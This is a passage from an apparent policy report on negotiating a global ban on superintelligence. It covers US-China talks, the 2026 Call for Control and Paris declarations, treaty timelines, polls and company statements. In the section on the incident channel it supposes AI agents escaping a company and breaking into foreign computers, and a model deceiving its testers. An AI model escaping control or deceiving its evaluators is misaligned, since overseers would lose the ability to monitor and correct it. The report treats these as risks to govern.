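Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China, reasoning that the two together could persuade or pressure nearly every other country to join, while neither can achieve much alone. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but did nothing about third countries, someone else would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement and amends it by consensus. They could admit other powerful states to the Council later. Parties outside the Council could suggest amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them.

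Two rival powers have drafted a global treaty before. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other states then won changes, including a duty on the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Almost every state has joined the treaty, although it still gives five countries a privileged position. A text that favours the United States and China could therefore attract wide support if other governments had a real chance to change it.

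This route is weak because it produces nothing until both governments want a deal. They have occasions to talk. AsiaOne notes that President Xi Jinping was on his way to Washington for a state visit while the Security Council met in September. But they could use such talks to agree on mild rules that protect their lead over everyone else.

Middle powers could begin without waiting for the United States or China. Canada did this with landmines in 1996, when it brought together governments that already wanted a ban and promised them a treaty to sign within about a year. The United States, China and Russia never joined the resulting convention, but it still did a great deal of good, because every country that gave up its landmines made some people safer. A superintelligence treaty among middle powers would work less well, because its members would have a small share of the world's AI supercomputers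 and would mostly be banning something they could not yet do themselves.

Such a coalition would also be useful because its members could write the treaty text, test inspections in their own data centres and agree on how to describe the danger before the two leading powers were ready. The Netherlands would give the coalition some economic weight, because it is home to the only company that builds the most advanced lithography machines.

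Cooperation between middle powers has not gone that far. On 12 November 2026, British and Norwegian ministers signed a statement of intent that includes looking for ways their AI governance initiatives could reinforce each other. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that it creates no rights or obligations. The ministers also plan in it to work more closely on computing infrastructure and AI for defence, as their governments want to expand AI as well as make it safer.

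### The Call for Control and the Paris declaration

Two declarations from autumn 2026 are the closest thing to a diplomatic basis for a summit. Neither mentions a ban on superintelligence even as a possibility.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. It contains three requests. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

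Reports differ on how many countries signed. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, counts 22, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 and the European Commission. The text carries 22 names. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission, which leaves 20 states:

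- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Türkiye
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates
- **Africa:** Kenya and South Africa
- **North America:** Canada

The United States, China, India, Japan and the United Kingdom are not on the list. France did not join either, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* points out, although it convened the Security Council on the subject two days later. Leaders of other countries can still endorse the Call.

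The request for an institution is the part most relevant to a ban. Summits usually depend on a host's enthusiasm, whereas this institution would have to convene governments whenever AI passed an agreed level. Supporters of a prohibition could then present their proposal at that meeting. But the signatories ask UN members only to "explore" the idea, and they do not say which capabilities would count, who would measure them, or what governments should do once they met. In the announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), Støre went a little further and said that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them. His statement could justify a slowdown, but it does not call for a prohibition.

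President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting in Paris on 9 November that produced the second declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the first six governments to sign. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. All of the first six except France had also signed the Call for Control. In total, 24 states support at least one of the two declarations.

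The signatories in Paris promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository of non-sensitive test results, and better ways to warn one another of serious incidents. Developers also committed to mechanisms that can shut a model down, "including during training and internal use". That wording would be useful in a ban because it covers dangers that can arise before a company releases a model. But the signatories' overall aim differs from that of a ban. They begin by stating a shared interest in building advanced AI and making it "widely available to all".

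The companies' signatures also have a drawback. Firms that would have to stop work under a ban are unlikely to help write one, and a summit that required their agreement would probably end with testing standards. Google and Meta did not sign. The United States did not sign either, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and the text contains no shared limits on risk.

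Even the wording differs slightly between the French and Canadian versions. In the French version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version of that sentence leaves out verification. This may be only a late edit, and it has little effect on a political statement, but governments could spend months arguing over that word in a treaty.

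### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Governments discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, at UN talks in Geneva. The talks fall under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

The convention's members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. By September 2026 they had a draft text that all of them accepted as a basis for further work, and more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate a binding instrument, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). At a forum in New York that month, Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, urged members to open those negotiations at their review conference in November.

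After 13 years of discussion, the states that want a treaty were still asking for negotiations to begin. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules, and in a forum that decides by consensus, either can stop the other states from going ahead.

Deciding by consensus did keep the major military powers in the talks, and it produced a draft that none of them has disowned. In 1995, members of the same convention adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which banned these lasers before armies used them widely. Few armed forces at the time thought the lasers were worth defending. Autonomous weapons are harder to give up because armies already use them and expect to need more.

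As with the lasers, no army would have to surrender superintelligence, because nobody has it yet. But the governments and companies closest to building it expect enormous gains. A consensus forum would give each of those governments a veto at every step, from the agenda to the final text. If a superintelligence summit required consensus, it should at least set a date after which willing states could continue negotiating elsewhere. The 70 states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons have that option now, and the prospect of being left out may be more likely to persuade reluctant governments than another session in Geneva.

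### A pause triggered by AI progress

All these forums run on a diplomatic calendar. An unfinished proposal from Forethought would instead time the meeting according to progress in AI. The United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for one month when an "intelligence explosion" seemed about to begin. This term means a period in which AI enormously speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI. An expert panel would decide when this point had been reached, guided by AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic data.

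During the month, the United States would host a convention to draft several treaties. The treaties could limit further AI development and the spread of powerful models, and cover new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital minds. Other countries could send delegates if they also paused verifiably and refrained from aggressive acts such as stealing model weights. The United States would probably still make the final decisions. The proposal compares this with the founding of the UN, whose charter the United States largely wrote.

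The case for waiting is that leaders would understand the danger better and could use more capable AI to help them think it through. A clear trigger would also make it harder for politicians to put off a decision while AI gradually improved. A month is short enough that a leading country could pause and keep its lead. If the United States is six months ahead, as Scher and colleagues suggest, a month's pause would use up only part of that lead.

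Forethought acknowledges several objections to its proposal. The leading country might prefer to press on and gain power over everyone else. If it gained that power, it could also ignore whatever the convention had agreed. Forethought replies that a pause would make other countries less likely to steal models, cut off supplies or attack, and that the treaties could include means of enforcement, such as an agreement to develop AI jointly afterwards. Timing is another difficulty, because the plan suits only an acceleration that lasts months or a few years, which Forethought considers most likely. If the acceleration took days, delegates would arrive too late, and if it took many years, ordinary diplomacy would be enough.

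Readers of the proposal also worried that governments might wait for a threshold that AI never crosses and neglect dangers that build up gradually, or that the experts might wrongly announce an intelligence explosion because of a benchmark result. One reader added that sceptical governments might make generous promises because they never expected to have to keep them. That could help a ban, because a government that thinks superintelligence is impossible would see no loss in agreeing to stop before it arrives.

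The most serious problem in late 2026 is where to set the trigger. Forethought wants it early enough that AI does not yet pose a serious risk of taking control, and late enough that the explosion is plainly near. METR estimates that AI already accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so a reasonable panel might find that the trigger has been reached. Another could wait until AI ran a whole research programme without people. Governments would have to agree on the tests and appoint the panel before they knew which country the result would favour, because afterwards each side would have a reason to dispute it. A month is also very little time to write a treaty, though it could be enough to finish one that negotiators had already drafted, or to agree on a longer pause.

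### Five stages from transparency to a ban

Scher and colleagues describe a slower way for governments to get from their present relations to a full agreement. They call it a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

| Stage | The United States and China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First transparency | Issue a joint declaration, promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start to track chips | Begin talks on how to govern AI |
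| 2. Regular communication | Open secure channels, give each other confidential yearly reports on important AI systems, and announce large training runs in advance | Voluntarily disclose data centres and large models |
| 3. Limits and trials | Lead negotiations on the compute limit, chip monitoring and research restrictions, and test ways to verify how chips are used | Make safety commitments and invest in shared research |
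| 4. The agreement | Put the full agreement into practice | Join and apply it |
| 5. Preparation for superintelligence | Work on alignment, misuse and concentration of power | Contribute to the same work |

The yearly reports in the second stage would cover each system's purpose, capabilities and hardware, and the locations and capacities of data centres. They would leave out model weights and algorithms, so neither country would have to reveal its most valuable secrets. Other states could later report in the same format. Inspectors would gain experience during the third stage, before a mistake could lead to an accusation of breaking the treaty.

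The United States and China took a small step of this kind in 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The proposed promise on cyberattacks would build on that agreement. Scher and colleagues also list measures that need no treaty, such as hotlines between American and Chinese officials, better knowledge of where AI chips are, and research on devices that report how a chip is being used.

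Each of these steps is worth taking even if the next one never comes, but the first two stages don't limit training, and the third only opens negotiations about it. Laboratories could keep building stronger models for years during this process. Scher and colleagues set no dates for the stages, though they warn elsewhere in their paper that delay makes verification harder as chips spread and AI starts to speed up its own development. Governments that took this warning seriously would run the stages in parallel and freeze the largest training runs while they negotiated.

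### How long treaties take

Earlier treaties took between nine months and almost 13 years from the start of talks to signature. In the table, talks start with the first formal negotiations or, for the nuclear treaty, with the first American draft.

| Treaty | Talks began | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Time to signature | Time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 2 years 11 months | 4 years 7 months |
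| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 12 years 10 months | 17 years 1 month |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | January 1982 | March 1985 | September 1988 | 3 years 2 months | 6 years 8 months |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 9 months | 2 years 1 month |
| Landmine convention | October 1996 | December 1997 | March 1999 | 1 year 2 months | 2 years 5 months |

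The starting dates are debatable. The Montreal Protocol looks especially fast because the Vienna Convention, a general agreement with few firm duties, had already created the forum and the working relationships. Counted from the first ozone talks in 1982, the protocol took seven years to enter into force. The negotiators of the landmine convention saved time by leaving out states that objected. A superintelligence ban would need something much closer to the chemical weapons talks, which included the major powers, required consensus and had to settle detailed inspections of private industry.

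AI would change a great deal during any of these periods. According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel reported that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. If a treaty takes *m* months and the doubling time is *d* months, the size grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*). Over the 29 months the landmine convention took, that is a factor of about 18 at the slower rate and 150 at the faster one. Over the 55 months the non-proliferation treaty took, it is about 230 even at the slower rate. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. But better methods could also undermine a fixed compute limit over those 55 months, so a limit written into the first draft could be badly out of date before the treaty took effect.

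States can avoid some of the delay by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, as the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade operated provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. The parties to a superintelligence ban could stop the largest training runs on the day they signed and leave inspections and national laws for later. That would shorten the dangerous interval after signature but not the one before it, which is why a prepared text and an early freeze are so important.

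The drafters could also borrow the entry-into-force rule of the Montreal Protocol, which required at least 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals. A treaty on AI could use shares of the world's computing power instead. On the scientific panel's figures, a two-thirds threshold could not be met without the United States, and any threshold above 85% would also require China. Middle powers could then sign early, knowing the treaty would not bind them while the leading countries raced ahead.

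## Where governments, legislatures and the public stand

Support for controlling AI comes in three degrees. Expressing concern means saying that AI is dangerous or that humans must stay in charge of it. Supporting oversight means wanting developers to accept outside tests, report incidents or follow common standards, by law or voluntarily. Supporting prohibition means wanting a binding rule against developing superintelligence. By early December 2026, many governments supported oversight, but no government discussed here, including the United States and China, had endorsed prohibition. Some legislators go further than these governments, as do majorities in several opinion polls.

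### The United States

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not stifle AI, which he said would be bigger than the industrial revolution, and that the Department of Justice would help monitor it, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He also dismissed AI safety advocates' warnings by comparing them to warnings about climate change, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

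He is less hostile to domestic checks if companies agree to them. On 29 September he and company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) names six companies that have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord does not stop anyone from training a stronger model, and it gives other governments no part in the checking. It could still help a later treaty, because auditors would gain experience inside the laboratories that international inspectors would have to visit.

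Congress is the main source of pressure for a ban within the American government. Sanders and Casar have introduced their bill, and Casar wants the next Congress to take up a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Republican losses in the November midterm elections gave the Democrats control (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), but that does not mean a majority supports a ban. Trump could also veto a bill that passed, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses.

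A treaty would be even harder to conclude without the president's support. The Senate can approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, or 67 senators if all are present, but only the president can negotiate and ratify it. Presidents have concluded some international agreements with simple majorities in both houses instead. This requires fewer votes, but the president must still initiate the agreement. Unless Trump changes his mind, the United States will not join a prohibition before his term ends in January 2029, whatever Congress does.

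American officials might still attend a summit. They went to the UN's AI dialogue in Geneva and Macron's meeting in Paris, and made their own case at both. If invited, the United States would most likely send a mid-ranking delegation that would argue for growth and decline to sign.

### China

President Xi Jinping said in Washington in September that AI development must be "always under human control", and he repeated the point to Trump in November. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported that his foreign minister, Wang Yi, went further on 23 October and proposed that China and the United States "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards". The White House has not accepted any such proposal.

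China would rather settle such rules in a forum where the United States does not set the terms. When a reporter asked in September whether talks between the two countries would be enough to govern AI worldwide, the Chinese foreign ministry said the UN should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. Both ideas appeal to developing countries that want access to AI, and neither involves a halt. Wang also paired safety with "common prosperity" in his remarks.

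"Human control" is a flexible phrase. Supporters of a ban can argue that nobody could control a superintelligence, so a government that insists on control must oppose building one. A Chinese official could also say that AI is under human control whenever the state supervises the company that makes it. Negotiators could make use of the phrase if Beijing agreed on what counts as a loss of control and what a developer must do to prevent it.

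Sceptics can also discount China's statements because, while the United States refuses global rules, China gets credit for calling for them without having to admit inspectors. Slower progress would also suit whichever country is behind. The Chinese leadership may still be sincere, since a country that is behind can fear an accident as much as the one ahead. Either way, nobody will know how much China would accept until the United States makes an offer.

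Chip controls are the main obstacle on the Chinese side. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The new limits extend to overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The best chip licensed Chinese buyers can get is Nvidia's second-tier H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

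China could see a treaty that counts chips as another form of US export controls, since it would have to tell foreigners where its hardware is at the request of the country that has been cutting off its supply. Yet an equal limit on training would constrain the United States more, because American companies have much more computing power than Chinese ones and would have more capacity they could no longer use for large training runs. China might therefore accept a common cap more readily than a system of licences and export controls run by Washington.

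The controls also reduce American leverage over time. Bessent said there were few Chinese orders for the H200 because Chinese companies are trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were many years behind. If China made all its own hardware, it would have less to lose from an embargo and less reason to join a treaty to end one.

### The Washington summit

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* found only uncertain promise in the new consultation channels the two governments had announced.

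AI became a separate subject in US-China talks in September. On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. Four days later, the Chinese commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during the latest round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

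Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. The heads of OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX attended the state dinner. China and the United States then announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and open a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The visit brought no major breakthroughs, though Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders personally.

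The White House calls the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed to use the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Xinhua's announcement, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), refers only to artificial intelligence. Washington uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the confusing name does not commit anyone to discuss superintelligence.

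The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If AI agents escaped from a Chinese company and broke into American computers, a quick message from Beijing might persuade Washington that it was not under attack by the Chinese state. But Berkowitz points out that the governments had not made clear which incidents would count or what they would tell each other. They might not report an escape that did no damage abroad, or a model that deceived its testers, although both would be valuable warnings. The two sides also would not learn through a channel for accidents that the other had begun a very large training run.

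Neither government promised to limit or slow AI development. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes bold joint action very difficult (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

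Scher and colleagues describe five stages, and the two countries have begun part of the second, which involves secure communication. They have not taken up the yearly reports or the advance notice of large training runs, which would be natural to request next.

### What the November talks produced

Bessent said on 10 November that Washington wanted the two sides to use the next round to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. It also wanted them to alert each other through the incident channel. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that these exchanges came with no commitment to slow development.

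| Date in 2026 | Place | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Beijing | New channels for consultation |
| 20 September | New York | The United States proposes an incident alert system |
| 23–25 September | Washington | Agreement on a regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| 19 November | Shenzhen | An understanding, reported by Bessent, that humans take part in military decisions |
| Mid-December | Miami | The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 |

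Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He first referred to "any military decisions", then said more narrowly that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Under the narrower version, a drone could still choose a single target by itself if neither government considered that a major action.

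The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for permanent human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The two accounts do not contradict each other, since a readout can leave things out. But an understanding that only one side has described in public is a weak basis for accusing the other of breaking it.

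In a television interview, Trump said he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation meant to suppress the technology. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control.

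Optimists can point out that Trump rejected any international scheme in September but was willing to discuss a minimal arrangement with China two months later. He seems to object much more to UN rules than to a bargain between two leaders, which favours starting with the United States and China. However, the military understanding concerns how armies use AI, and a government could keep to it while its companies built a superintelligence. The public accounts of Shenzhen contain no agreed tests, no definition of an incident and no limit on training.

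A quarrel over tariffs could also end the AI talks. The first AI dialogue took place within the trade negotiations, Bessent leads on both subjects, and the tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. Linking the two does give AI regular attention from senior officials, and it lets one side offer trade concessions in return for restraint on AI. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that the two sides might start with something easy to build trust.

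### Other governments

Among the larger powers, the European Union regulates AI most strictly. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires the developer to test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Sanders–Casar bill would go further than these duties and pause work at the same compute threshold.

France supports oversight and wants a frontier model of its own. President Macron told the UN General Assembly that countries must be able to audit AI models without depending on a few private companies, and that France intended to take part in the race to build them (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). He proposed that countries pool money and computing power to develop an open-source frontier model, so that nobody would be a vassal of the great powers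 (정, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*, 2026). A low compute limit would forbid that project. Anyone can copy an open model, so nobody could recall one that turned out to be dangerous.

The United Kingdom signed the Paris declaration and has promised to put control of AI at the centre of its G20 presidency. India has hosted one of the AI summits but joined neither declaration. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, used his UN speech to call for regulation of AI and the large technology companies.

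Russia has said the least. On 19 November Vladimir Putin met Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, the first face-to-face meeting of the three countries' leaders. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) lists UN reform, energy and nuclear risk among the subjects of their joint declaration, but not AI. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Russia has much less computing power than the United States or China, so its refusal would do less immediate damage to a ban, but it could still veto a binding Security Council order.

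The last column of the table is a forecast based on each government's conduct so far.

| Government | Furthest position so far | Response to a summit on prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary oversight at home | Might attend, but would refuse to sign |
| China | Oversight through global standards | Would probably attend, but would not sign without the United States |
| European Union | Binding oversight | Would attend and press for common testing rules |
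| France | Oversight, alongside a frontier model of its own | Would attend and resist a low compute limit |
| United Kingdom | Oversight | Would attend and look for wording that the United States could accept |
| India | No clear position on oversight of frontier AI | Might attend if the agenda included access to AI |
| Russia | No clear position | Would attend if China and the United States did |
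| Other signatories of the two declarations | Oversight | Would attend, and a few might sign |

Supporters of oversight may not go on to support prohibition. Some governments want independent testing so that development can continue with public confidence, and they would regard a ban as a failure of that policy. Others might come to support a ban if tests kept revealing dangers that developers could not fix. The summit's host could tell the two groups apart by asking each government in advance what test result would lead it to support a halt.

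### Legislators in Britain and Canada

ControlAI's count of more than 125 British and 30 Canadian lawmakers is the best evidence of support in parliaments outside the United States, but it is a small share of each parliament. Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 1,400 members of Britain's two houses have signed. In Canada, the figure is about one in fifteen of the 448 seats in the House of Commons and the Senate.

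The text that British members endorsed is also milder than the campaign's aim. They agreed that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, asked the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", and praised specialised AI for its benefits to science and medicine. A member could sign this and still prefer licences and safety tests to a ban. The signatures therefore show wide concern and firm support for oversight, but probably fewer members support prohibition.

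ControlAI presumably gained signatures by asking for less, as the Center for AI Safety did with its one-sentence statement in 2023. As a result, a minister can't tell how many of the 125 signatories would vote for a treaty that closed laboratories in London. A second statement with a plain commitment to prohibition would attract fewer names, but a summit's organisers would learn more from it.

Backbenchers have limited power over treaties. In both countries the government negotiates and ratifies them, and Parliament's main influence comes from its control over the laws needed to carry them out. Legislators can still put pressure on ministers, and a cross-party list helps because no party can dismiss the subject as its opponents' cause.

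### Opinion polls

Polls show more support for strict measures than governments have given, although the results depend heavily on the question asked. In a January 2025 YouGov survey of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, 60% favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans, while 87% favoured a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release.

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The 64% includes both people who want a conditional prohibition and people who want a permanent one. The conditional answer is also easy to give, because few people would say that a company should build something before knowing it is safe.

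Polls test commitment better when they mention a drawback. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological strength, asked 3,128 American adults to choose between safety rules and speed. Eighty percent would keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. However, the question did not mention lost jobs, falling share prices or medicines delayed by years, all of which opponents of a ban would bring up in a real campaign.

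Americans favour caution by a smaller margin when a poll mentions competition with China. In a 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, half of American voters wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and testing. Another 23% wanted it to build such AI as fast as possible to outpace China, and the rest chose neither. That margin of about two to one is much smaller than the one in the Gallup survey, but the polls asked different people different questions, so the size of the difference means little. A pollster could measure the effect of mentioning China by asking half the sample about a ban and the other half the same question with a sentence about China added.

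All four polls were conducted before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which may have strengthened opinions. They were also conducted before the American government adopted its new name for AI, which may now distort answers to any question about banning "superintelligence".

Campaigners commissioned some of these surveys, and all of them measure what people say when asked. Few voters choose a candidate because of AI treaties. Judging by the polls, a leader who agreed to a prohibition at a summit would probably not face immediate public anger. The polls are much weaker evidence that a leader who refused would lose an election.

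### What company leaders say about slowing down

The heads of the leading American companies became much more open to restraint in September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic announced a precautionary slowdown in AI development, according to ABC News's article on the summit. Sam Altman scaled back OpenAI's work the same month and wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." The companies also faced pressure from their own staff. One Anthropic researcher resigned over what he saw as reckless risks, and a senior safety researcher there put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at 10%.

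Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk". OpenAI asked governments and the operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing threat information. The two leaders have expressed concern and asked for oversight, but neither has asked governments to prohibit superintelligence. A prohibition would be very different from a slowdown for companies whose investors expect them to build superintelligence.

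Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" while the two men were on their way to the UN to ask for it (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Earlier that month, he had told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins." The companies therefore cannot count on their own government to make them all slow down, and any company that slows down alone loses customers and staff. An agreement among themselves could also break competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. A government rule would avoid that problem.

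Critics suspect that AI companies want rules that would protect their lead. A freeze at today's level would favour the companies with the best existing models, but a ban as strict as the one Scher and colleagues propose would stop those companies from training successors. A company's support for such a ban would be better evidence of its sincerity than support for a general slowdown.

The warning about China has become the companies' main reason for continuing, and it is serious if Scher and colleagues are right that a Chinese company could catch up in about six months. But it is an argument against stopping alone, and it would be much weaker if American officials could confirm that Chinese laboratories had stopped too.

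## Why states would join a ban and stay in it

Supporters of a ban expect governments to join it out of self-interest, including governments that reject it today. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. The argument has three premises:

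1. An uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger every state, including the one that built it.
2. National leaders can come to believe this.
3. States can make restraint mutual, so that none of them holds back alone.

If all three are true, joining a ban serves each state's own interest and nobody has to act out of altruism.

### Whether every state is in danger

A government that would never choose to build an uncontrolled superintelligence might still gamble on a project that could bring it either enormous power or catastrophe. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concedes that a leader who saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might well go ahead. It argues that the real odds are far worse, because nobody is close to being able to control such a system.

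People who want the United States to race to superintelligence usually assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply that, if so, a rival about to lose the race would have a strong reason to attack before it ended. Even a government that completely trusted its own engineers would have to get through that period without a war. This argument holds only if the rival notices in time and has the means to strike.

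The premise is easier to accept for countries with no prospect of building superintelligence. They would face either a system that nobody controlled or one that another government controlled, and they could not prevent either by staying out of a ban.

### Whether leaders can come to believe it

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments take the danger more seriously than they used to. After the warnings of 2023, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park that mentioned catastrophic risks, and by May 2024 eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. But an election can quickly undo this kind of progress, as happened when President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office.

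Browne notes that some scientists on the Manhattan Project feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead with the test. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence. Browne takes this as a reason to stop, but it also leaves scientists with no calculation to show a sceptical president.

A frightening accident might persuade leaders to support a ban. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, expects such "warning shots" to fail, because a disaster short of extinction would not reduce what a state could gain by winning the race. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a small test of this prediction. The United States and China did not stop AI development, but within three months they had agreed to open an incident channel and company leaders had called for restraint.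 It is hard to know how much the attack contributed to these steps.

### A game with two states

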